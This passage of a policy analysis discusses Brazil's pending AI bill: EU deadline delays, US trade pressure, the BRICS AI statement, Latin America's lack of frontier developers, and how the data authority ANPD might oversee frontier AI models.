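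The EU has also partly retreated. It has postponed its high-risk duties for listed uses, including police uses, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, because technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. A Brazilian deputy can reasonably ask why Brazil should impose duties that Europe found premature. But the EU kept its duties on general-purpose models and its police bans in force, so the delay weakens the case for following the EU on high-risk uses and hardly affects the case for following it on frontier models.

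Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, predicted in 2022 that the Brussels effect would be limited for AI. He expected it to be strongest for products and online platforms that operate across borders, and weak for software that companies adapt to local customers. By his reasoning, we would expect police systems to differ between countries even while frontier developers keep one set of safety documents.

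Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, plans a bill without risk categories. If she succeeds, Chile will move away from Europe's approach to regulating uses of AI, but it could still adopt a short law on frontier models like California's, which has no risk classes for uses.

#### Trade pressure

The United States has made Brazilian technology rules a trade issue. In July 2025 Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, opened an investigation into Brazil's practices in digital trade, electronic payments and other areas. That summer Trump raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50 per cent, citing Brazil's treatment of American social media companies and the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. A law that made American developers pay Brazilian rights holders could provoke a similar response.

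The Chamber's latest vote suggests that US pressure has limits. On 1 December 2026, Mann (2026, *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote*) reported that this pressure was growing, with deputies yet to vote on a bill to give Cade, the antitrust agency, power over giant platforms. They passed it within two days. The bill would stop large platforms from favouring their own products (Vilanova, 2026, *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*). It could affect Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft (The Rio Times, 2026, *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill*), and the Senate decides next.

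This bill directly affects five American companies, so it should have been an easy target if American pressure alone could stop Brazilian technology laws. The AI bill's length, the copyright disputes and the election probably explain its delay better than American pressure does. Pressure could still change the AI bill's content, most likely in the copyright section. The US government has little apparent reason to spend much effort on Brazil's watchlist rules.

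#### The BRICS statement and the missing developers

At their Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025, the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, adopted a statement on the global governance of AI. It gives the United Nations the central role and stresses digital sovereignty and the right to development. Data Privacy Brasil's proposals to the Chamber show that these priorities can coexist with European rules. The proposals cite the statement among their sources and would add technological sovereignty to the bill's principles, but they also base their definition of vulnerable groups on the EU AI Act. They leave the bill's definition of systemic risk unchanged.

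The statement weakens the assumption that Brazil would want to join a club of countries led by Europe or the United States. Of the six countries, only Brazil belongs to BRICS, and Argentina declined an invitation in 2023. The region therefore has no common position to bring to a negotiation on frontier AI.

Latin America has no frontier AI developer. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence leads Latam-GPT, a regional model built on one of Meta's open models, but its training took far less computing power than California's threshold for frontier models. A Latin American regulator would have to supervise companies whose engineers, records and computers are abroad. It would also have less reason than Brussels or Sacramento to hire specialists, because it would have few local companies to inspect.

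### Which inferences hold

The case for convergence is stronger for frontier AI documentation than for police uses, even though the visible agreement among Brazil, Peru and Chile is about classes of use. If frontier rules converge in Latin America, it will probably be more because of the paperwork foreign developers already produce than because of the risk classes.

Three lessons from the police rules carry over to frontier AI. The first is that late bargaining weakens duties to act before harm occurs. The Senate dropped the requirement that a judge approve every live search from one part of the bill, and the duty to reduce the risks of generative AI from another. People who want strong frontier rules should therefore read the last draft as closely as the first.

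Self-classification is a problem in both cases, because a police force can decide that its tool only assists detectives and a developer can decide that its model poses no systemic risk. A threshold based on computing power would remove much of that discretion, but computing power is a rough measure of capability, and the ANPD would have to revise the threshold as training methods improved.

The ANPD's limited staff would also affect oversight of both surveillance and frontier AI. Specialists assigned to frontier models would not be available to audit cameras, and the agency would have to compete for the few engineers who understand the most advanced systems. Zanatta and Rielli contrast the EU's central AI Office with Brazil's reliance on existing regulators, none of which specialises in testing general-purpose models.

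A jurisdiction with wide police exceptions does not necessarily have lax rules for frontier AI, as California shows. A good frontier law also does not protect someone whom police stop after a false match, because even a developer that tests its model thoroughly cannot control whether a warrant is out of date.

The ANPD's residual power should cover frontier developers, even though its power over the police is doubtful, because selling access to a model is an economic activity. When the ANPD stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' data in 2024, Meta withdrew some generative AI features from Brazil. The episode shows that the agency has leverage, and that using it can leave Brazilians without a product for a while.

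The lack of local developers is a good reason for Brazil not to copy the AI Office, but it doesn't justify having no frontier rules. Brazil has more than 200 million potential customers, so it can require companies that want to sell there to share what they have already told other regulators. The Chamber could let developers file their European or Californian safety documents with the ANPD, add a deadline for reporting incidents that affect Brazil, and restore the duty to reduce foreseeable risks. The filing rule would be a small burden on developers. Restoring the duty would reopen the dispute over freedom of expression unless the Chamber left out the words on information integrity that senators fought over.
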